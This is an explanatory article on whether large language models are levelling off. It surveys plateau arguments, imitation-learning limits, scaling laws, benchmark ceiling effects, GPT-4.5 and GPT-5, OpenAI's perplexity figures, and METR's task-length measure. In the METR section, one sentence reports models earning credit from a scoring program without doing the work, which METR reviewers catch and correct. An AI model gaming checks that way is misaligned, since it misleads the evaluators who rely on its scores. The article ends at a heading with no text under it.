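# Whether large language models are levelling off at mediocre performance, and what that means for human-level AI

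## What the plateau claim says

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to follow instructions and solve tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Since 2022, critics have repeatedly responded to announcements of LLM breakthroughs by saying that the work is adequate but not excellent, and that getting further will take something new. Many of these critics expect LLMs to level off, or "plateau", before they reach human-level AI, which here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Others expect the current line of systems to reach that level and surpass it.

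### How developers make and run LLMs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network goes through a very large collection of text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that the actual next word gets a higher probability in similar contexts. Developers track progress with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. They can lower it fairly reliably by scaling, which means adding computing power, data or parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) without changing the method. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), however, they largely cannot predict when a falling loss will bring a particular skill. Much of the plateau dispute comes from that uncertainty.

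Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes training on human preferences between answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward when an automatic check finds the result correct.

Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, for instance to reason for longer or to attempt one problem many times. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step, so a test score always depends on both the model and the harness.

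### Four claims under one word

People who predict a plateau may mean any of four things:

- Slowdown: the rate of improvement has fallen markedly, or soon will, and will stay low.
- Mediocrity: improvement stops near the level of an average competent person, clearly below the best people in the field.
- Gap: some skills stay poor however much others improve.
- New methods: large further gains need techniques that the field does not yet have.

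Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If progress in some skill slowed only after the models had passed every human, the slowdown claim would be right and the mediocrity claim wrong. If laboratories keep inventing new techniques in time to keep progress from slowing, the slowdown claim would be wrong even though the new-methods claim was right.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, confused a slowdown with a gap in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that LLMs will level off before they amount to "transformative AI", AI that would radically change the world, and he counted himself as one. He described two routes to the view. Some people hold, on theoretical grounds, that LLMs are the wrong sort of machine for what transformative AI would have to do. Others find current models unimpressive and calculate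 that the world will run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough. Only the second argument implies a slowdown, because the first is compatible with any rate of progress.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the top of the post, saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to Stockfish, a leading chess program. The 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, so there is no plateau in sight, but chess engines are still not going to take over the world. He said he should have written that LLMs might or might not keep getting better at some things, but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep LLMs from ever becoming transformative. He allowed that "plateau" would still fit in one sense, because a chess engine would level off at 50% on an exam made up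 half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia.

Suppose successive engines take that exam and solve 60%, 80% and 98% of the chess puzzles but none of the trivia. Their totals are 30%, 40% and 49%, and no later engine can pass 50% without answering some trivia. The total flattens because the examiner made half the questions trivia and because scores on the chess half are nearing their maximum (a ceiling effect). If nine tenths of the questions were chess, the same engines would score 54%, 72% and 88%, and would appear to be improving strongly. An average over many skills therefore cannot confirm or refute the gap claim. Settling it requires examining each skill separately and then arguing about which skills matter.

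That makes the gap claim harder to refute than the others. Progress on other skills doesn't count against it, so it can be tested only if the person making it names the missing skill in advance. Byrnes did not name one in the 2023 post. He declined to argue for his view there, partly because he thought ideas about what LLMs lack could bring dangerous AI sooner. That may be a good reason not to explain his view, but it means readers cannot check his conclusion.

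The new-methods claim is vague in a different way, because its meaning depends on what counts as new. A commenter under Byrnes's post separated three positions: that the current setup will fail however large it gets; that a transformer (the network design behind today's LLMs) will fail if it trains only on language but might succeed with other training; and that a language model will fail with this design but might succeed with another. People can cite reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the new method that proved them right if they meant "pretraining alone will not be enough", but not if they meant "no descendant of GPT-3 will be enough".

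### Where the claim comes from

The blogger nostalgebraist made an early and careful statement of the claim in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a response to enthusiasm about GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. He agreed that loss would keep falling as developers added computing power and data, perhaps all the way to the irreducible noise in text. He also agreed that a model that captured every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities. But he questioned how much smarter a model would get with each feasible increase in scale. The abilities people care about might come only with the last small reduction in loss, after scale had grown by many orders of magnitude.

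His explanation was that the loss penalises the worst predictions most heavily, so each addition of capacity goes disproportionately to whatever the model does worst. The model therefore becomes "sort-of-decent-I-guess" at everything before it masters anything. In his view, scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already show, so the text makes sense for longer stretches between failures, but the model gains no fundamentally new strength. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities.

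His evidence was weaker than the mechanism he proposed. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model some 500 times smaller. But GPT-3 was given only a handful of solved examples in a prompt, and nostalgebraist insisted that prompting is a poor way to find out what a model can do, because the model first has to infer the task from the prompt. The comparison could therefore mean that scale had added little, or that prompting had failed to show the benefits of scale. He published the post as an unfinished draft, four months after writing it, with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. He also added preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, which count against the picture of smooth, uniform gains because performance on two tasks jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

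*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a post from January 2022, appeared in forums where few people were arguing this side. Its author had seen many optimistic cases for ever larger GPT models and no pessimistic ones except nostalgebraist's.

The argument reached a wider public two months later through Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and now professor emeritus at New York University. Marcus had already written in 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". His 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, argued that neural networks suit jobs where "rough-ready results" will do and mistakes matter little, such as finding a rabbit in a photo collection, but do not suit radiology or driving. He wrote that the regularities linking scale to lower loss were only observations and might stop holding. He pointed to research in which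 models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software.

Of the four claims, the 2022 article mostly makes the ones about gaps and new methods. *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, a post Marcus wrote in November 2023, lists six things he had argued. Four concern persistent weaknesses: understanding wholes from their parts, made-up facts, unreliability and misinformation. The other two are that scale is not everything and that human-level AI needs a new paradigm. The list does not include a prediction that models would stop at the level of an average person, and the 2022 article hedged the slowdown with "may" and "perhaps". Later retellings are less precise. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus traced the phrase "diminishing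 returns" to the article and also said the article was about why scaling would not lead to human-level AI. Diminishing returns is a claim about the rate of progress, which is a separate question from whether scaling can lead to human-level AI.

The industry mostly responded with ridicule. In April 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", which Marcus (2025) quotes in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, joked that May about cars not hitting walls either, but by November 2023 Marcus could list him among the sceptics.

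The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more useful reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, where he described asking a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to test GPT. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 had got 63%. We don't conclude from this that she lacks some component of the adult mind, only that she does the same things less well. One child and a short list of questions are weak evidence about children or models, but Alexander's logical point holds. A low score can result from either a weak ability or an absent one, and only an absent ability supports the gap claim. Telling them apart requires seeing how the score changes as the models improve.

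### Why imitation might mean mediocrity

The imitation argument explains why progress should stop at the human average in particular, which a shortage of data or a missing component does not. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, and people write at every level of competence. nostalgebraist noted that much of this task is working out which mistakes the current writer is likely to make, and then making them. A model that does this perfectly should end up about as good as the people it imitates.

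Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the argument into mathematics and then tested it. Suppose that *k* people answer questions, that they all face the same spread of questions, and that each contributes equally to the training data. The predictor with the lowest possible loss gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the *k* people would give it. Now score each person by expected reward, R. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the imitator's score is simply the average of theirs:

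R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the highest individual R

The mediocrity claim follows mathematically from these assumptions, because a perfect imitator can never do better than the best person in its data, and it does worse than that person unless everyone in the data is equally good.

The theorem holds only if the model gives each answer as often as it predicts people would. Developers can change that with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model samples answers in proportion to its predictions. Near 0 it almost always gives the answer it rates most probable. Suppose four chess players out of ten find the winning move in a position, and the other six each play a different bad one. At temperature 1 a model that imitates these players finds the winning move 40% of the time. Near 0 it almost always plays the winning move, as the ten players would if they voted, because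 their errors are split among six moves with a tenth of the probability each.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games. Using about a billion games from the chess site Lichess, they trained small transformers (50 million parameters) to predict the next move. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, with no board, no rules and no player ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

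At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, at least 500 points above the first group and 200 above the second. At temperature 1, neither model showed such an advantage over the players it had trained on. In the games of the 1000-rated model, the lower temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances by only about two percentage points on average. The gain came mostly from a few positions where a typical weak player might blunder, and those positions decide games. So a model that only imitates can play better than everyone it imitates.

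The effect had a limit in the same experiment, where the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked variety. Averaging works only if people make different errors, and in the common positions where the researchers could measure variety, the choice of moves grew more uniform as the rating cap rose. They suggest thinking of a 1000-rated player as a noisy 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that a 2000-rated player has, and other 1500-rated players lack it too. This explanation is plausible but not established. All three models ended up near 1500, and with only three it is hard to rule out that 1500 is the limit for a small network playing without a board.

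Voting makes shared errors worse. If all six weak players in the example fall for the same tempting blunder, the low-temperature model plays it every time and does worse than the average player. Voting also does not produce a move that nobody would have considered. Zhang and colleagues call their result "just denoising of errors" and say it gives no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. Nostalgebraist also describes the process as denoising. He thought it was why large models would disappoint, but the chess result shows that it can add several hundred rating points.

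Voting is only one way a model can outperform the sources it learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two others, using simulated experts who write about a made-up world of fictional entities. They first confirmed the voting effect. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, because the experts' wrong answers varied while their right answers matched. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

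Then they let each expert specialise. Non-experts often share a misconception, so a vote fails. A model can still do well if people write more about what they know than what they don't, as lawyers write more about law. With enough such experts, a model reached near-perfect accuracy even when each one had only 1% of the facts right. This explains how a chatbot can know about more subjects than any living person, but it only lifts the model to the level of the best-informed source on each topic. Such a system would be an extraordinary generalist but could still fall short of the best people in every field.

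The hardest questions required one fact from each of two specialists, so no single expert could answer them. The model scored 34% on these, against 20% for a crude guessing rule. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the score to 37%, and preliminary tests suggested that a bigger model would help little. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the score above 60%, so in this small test extra computation when answering helped far more than extra variety in the data. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem back into one of finding the right specialist for each half. They also note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources has.

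The imitation argument is therefore sound only for a model trained entirely by imitation, a narrower case than its users often suppose. Zhang and colleagues restrict their analysis to that case, leaving post-training aside. The chess programs that far surpassed human play were not limited in this way. AlphaZero, which they cite, learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself, so human ratings did not cap its performance. Post-training with verifiable rewards gives LLMs a comparable source of improvement wherever a program can check the answer. Marcus observed in 2025 that the new reasoning systems' showcase results were all in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate verified data in bulk, and he doubted that the gains would carry over to the open-ended world. If he is right, mediocrity should last longest in work such as fiction, where no automatic check exists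 and the reward has to come from human taste.

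## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and returns to larger training runs

People on both sides of the debate have cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence about how much developers gain from more pretraining. That question is separate from the imitation argument, which is about what pretraining trains a model to do.

### What ten times the compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls as a power of the computing power, or "compute", that goes into training:

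L(C) = k × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the compute and k is a constant. The relationship holds if the developer enlarges the model and the dataset to match. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says OpenAI has usually increased compute around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Under this law, a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21%.

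Suppose a $1 million training run reaches a loss of 2.00. A $10 million run would then reach 1.78, a $100 million run 1.59 and a $1 billion run 1.42. The first extra $9 million lowers the loss by 0.22, while the last extra $900 million lowers it by only 0.17. So diminishing returns on money are part of the law. If the law had failed, a large run would have finished with a higher loss than the formula predicts. People use "diminishing returns" for both situations, which has confused the argument a good deal.

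The formula predicts loss rather than performance on the tasks users care about, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain on a task. Loss is an average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose 95 tokens in 100 are routine, with a loss of 0.5 each, and the other five determine whether an argument is correct, with a loss of 5 each. The average is 0.725. If a better model halves the loss on only those five tokens, the average falls to 0.6, a drop of 17%, but the probability the model assigns to each correct hard token rises twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8%.

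Errors also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a chain of 100 independent steps 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the chain 37% of the time.

None of this guarantees that a lower loss will help with any particular task. To find out, someone has to measure the tasks.

### Marcus's 2024 charts and the ceiling effect

Marcus tried to do this in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4's release, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He was answering Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes widely on AI and had claimed that LLM capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus correctly pointed out that the study behind the claim had measured efficiency rather than capability. It had found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. That is equivalent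 to having 2.8 times as much compute each year, which under Kaplan's law would lower the loss by about 5%.

Marcus then plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but barely changed from GPT-4 to the new GPT-4 Turbo. He called this tentative evidence of diminishing returns, but also raised the main objection, that a model scoring 85% cannot gain another 30 points because the maximum score is 100%.

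This is the ceiling effect, and it can flatten a chart even when models improve at a constant rate. Suppose each new model multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. If the first gets one question right for every one it gets wrong, the four models score as follows:

| Model | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 50% | – |
| Second | 4 | 80% | 30 |
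| Third | 16 | 94% | 14 |
| Fourth | 64 | 98.5% | 4 |

The gains shrink from 30 points to about 4, but each model makes fewer than half as many errors as the one before. Epoch AI cautions against comparing raw percentage points because going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Mistakes in the answer key make the comparison even less reliable by lowering the highest score a model can realistically reach. Marcus suggested that this maximum might be 95% on MMLU, which would leave a model at 85% with ten points to gain instead of fifteen.

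He suspected that the models had not yet reached the real ceiling on MMLU. To check, he looked at Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort words into hidden groups. He estimated that bright people score 90% or more, and the models were far below that, so a ceiling could not explain a plateau. The pattern was the same, with a big jump from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He added that several companies had caught up with GPT-4 but none had clearly passed it. He wrote that "the wall that I once warned about, in 2022, may finally be approaching".

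Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed maximum, so it can be used to check this. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. Hard benchmarks can therefore still separate strong models after easy ones have saturated (the best models score near the maximum). Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark, relating the index to the expected score. As in the example above, equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success by equal factors. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

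These are some of the scores in Epoch AI's 2026 table. Reasoning models are models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Release | ECI | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | No |
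| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Yes |

Marcus had described the preceding year accurately. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.4 points above GPT-4, well within the margin of error, and Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, was level with them at 126.5. So the lull was real, and not just an effect of models nearing the maximum score on MMLU.

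The pause didn't last, and thirteen months proved too short a period to tell it from a plateau. By October, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored nearly seven points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and o1 added another eight by December. Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate increased by 90% around April 2024, the month of Marcus's post predicting a slowdown. That date is approximate, and the first reasoning models came out only that September.

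### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sceptics had been saying this for years, but Sutskever had worked on large training runs himself. By then he was running a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and looking for something else to scale, and he was not predicting that AI progress would stop.

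OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks it probably began as an attempt at GPT-5, so OpenAI may have chosen the more modest name because the model fell short of its expectations.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, the highest of any non-reasoning model up to then. That was 11 points above GPT-4 after almost two years, or about six points a year, which matches the rate Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models in general. But the reasoning model o1 had scored five points higher two months earlier, and reasoning models have since advanced by 14 points a year. Two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released another non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5.

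These figures don't support the strong claim that the larger run brought no improvement. They are also weak evidence for scaling, because OpenAI had two years to improve its data and training methods as well as its computers, and the index cannot separate the effects. A controlled test would train two models by the same recipe with different amounts of compute and give both the same post-training. OpenAI has not published such a test for models of this size.

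OpenAI did not turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model, as it had done with smaller base models, which is some indirect evidence that the larger model was not much better. Either the gain was too small to justify the work, or the model was too slow and expensive to work with. Only the first explanation would count against scaling as a way to improve ability, since the second concerns speed and cost.

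### GPT-5

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. OpenAI said it matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on tasks from over 40 occupations. Many users were unimpressed, and within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back the older GPT-4o. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport wrote that GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine", better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

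Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI enlarged the models and the text it pretrained them on. Some time after GPT-4, he said, AI companies found that further enlargement brought smaller gains, and from about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his account, post-training improves products and raises scores on particular benchmarks, but it cannot produce the large, general improvements that AI executives were promising. He asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

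Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, drew a more limited conclusion. He had thought AI progress might accelerate sharply in 2025, but it was only somewhat faster than before, so he lowered his probability that AI would take over AI research within the next few years. This revision concerns the speed of progress and doesn't require believing that progress is levelling off.

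Part of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier and which scored only three points lower. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had scored about 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had already delivered most of that 24-point gain through o1 and o3. The index doesn't measure whether a model is pleasant to talk to, so it has no bearing on the petition. It also can't be used to answer Marcus's remark to Newport that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

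Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI has not disclosed the figures. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5's performance cannot show that larger training runs have stopped working, because its own run was smaller.

According to Epoch AI, developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found techniques for reasoning models, largely reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, that made extra post-training much more productive. Tripling post-training compute then improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was so small. In Epoch AI's illustration, a run with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million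 of the new post-training might match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI did not have time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, each trial costs more on a larger model, and the high-quality tasks it needs take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, since experiments use compute as well as the final training run.

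Newport and Epoch AI both say that companies moved towards post-training because it gave a better return, but they explain this differently. Newport thinks pretraining had faltered. If it had stopped working, companies would have little reason to go back to it. Epoch AI thinks post-training was temporarily the better investment. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget would catch up in eight months, and from then on tripling it would cost about as much as any other large expansion. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to return to larger runs overall, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

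On Newport's broader question, progress has not levelled off, at least on benchmarks. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 ten months later, and a more recent page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, lists 173 as the best score of any model. However, models are now also approaching the maximum score on the index's hard components. The same page gives a best score of 100% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, so it can no longer separate the leading models. The top of the scale depends on whatever harder benchmarks remain.

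### How far post-training can replace pretraining

If post-training can substitute for pretraining, we should be able to see where. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the chess experiment) asked what score a developer can hope for from a given amount of pretraining compute, and whether that score rises as post-training improves. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download.

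Models with similar compute vary widely in performance, so the researchers fitted a curve that 98% of models fall below, rather than an average, for each of six benchmarks. They treated this curve as the attainable score. A logistic function of the logarithm of compute worked well, so the curve rises and then flattens. At 10^24 arithmetic operations of pretraining, the attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

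They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. If nothing had changed, about 98% of the newer models should still fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, more of the newer models than expected scored above the curve. The original periods ended in March 2025, but the researchers also tested 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026. The old curves still held as upper limits in most cases, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

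The contrast is clearer at a fixed model size. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. These small models may still have been trained with a lot of compute, because a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of text. The newest mathematics gains appeared mainly among models with high pretraining compute.

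Post-training had greatly improved mathematics scores, but on the knowledge tests Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the attainable score before any post-training. Improving on those tests mostly required more pretraining. This supports part of Newport's account, since the gains from post-training were uneven, but it also means that larger pretraining runs could still bring gains that post-training, the cheaper method, did not. The study covers only models that companies chose to build, and none of its six benchmarks involves hours of work with tools. Models trained with a new recipe that few developers had tried could also score above the curve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

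### What OpenAI's perplexity figures show

In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct record of its pretraining, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It gives figures for how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text that they were not trained on. The text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

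Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that spreads its bets evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10, and a model that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1. For *n* tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

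Log-perplexity is the same as the loss in Kaplan's formula. The third column below converts the published figures, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Later OpenAI model that produced major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

Small differences in average loss per token compound over a text. At these losses, the 0.76 model would give the actual text of a 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would. If Kaplan's exponent applied to this code, which nobody has shown, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with the same method would take about 37 times the compute.

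Most of that fall is recent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 did better than either and scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity drops sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, the latest release, and is lower still for an internal model.

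Comparing these readings with the ECI gives a rough idea of how much everything other than pretraining contributed. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 on the index, 27 points more than GPT-4, though its base model was hardly better at prediction. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points more than GPT-4.5 with a similar base model. Zvi therefore concludes that progress from 2023 to late 2025, at least at OpenAI, came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Newport was right about this. Pachocki concedes that his measure misses the gains from reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity at all.

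The events of 2026 fit Epoch AI's account better than Newport's. OpenAI went back to pretraining and got large improvements from it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the work, but it doesn't say how much came from compute alone. The series therefore shows that pretraining could still produce large improvements, but not that Kaplan-style scaling, with the method held fixed, would have been enough.

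The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the graph does not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model that would have scored 0.82 with the old tokenizer then scores 0.91 with the new one, and the graph doesn't show the real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is such an artefact. Zvi doubts it but allows that it is possible, partly because there is little test data.

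A tokenizer problem would not explain the drop after GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. In one outside comparison, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But the test text is all code, so a company that put more code into its training data would lower this number without necessarily making its models better at anything else. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy.

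A better base model doesn't guarantee a good reception either. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the early reaction to GPT-6.2 Astra as mixed, citing complaints about how it communicates and benchmark scores slightly behind those of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various tests. Zvi thought it was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. GPT-5 got much the same reaction, and its base model had barely improved, so first impressions of a release, good or bad, are poor evidence about pretraining.

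Pachocki also claims that new abilities emerge as perplexity falls. He associates fluent conversation with 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning with 0.91 and groundbreaking mathematics with 0.76. Small reductions might matter more and more, in part because some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, or floor. If it were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove only 16% of the total loss but about half of the part that a model can remove. As models approached the floor, the loss curve would flatten even if each small step brought a larger gain in ability, so the flattening would not by itself be evidence of a plateau in ability.

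However, he matched these abilities to their scores afterwards. Many other things were improving over the same years, and Zvi points out that a correlation between perplexity and mathematical results does not show that one caused the other. A prediction would be better evidence, but Pachocki makes only a partial one. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be.

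## Task length and the curves fitted to it

Perplexity and the ECI both track improvement, but their units mean little outside AI. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the length of software task a leading model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasts of whether that growth will continue depend on the curve fitted to the data.

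### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it runs for two hours.

To measure how long a task is, METR first times people on it, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A program scores the results, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

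METR then has a model attempt each of the same tasks six separate times inside a harness. Reviewers look for attempts that received credit from the scoring program without doing the work, and correct those scores.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the results. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and a model with a two-hour horizon would do as follows:

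| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

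### Small errors over long tasks

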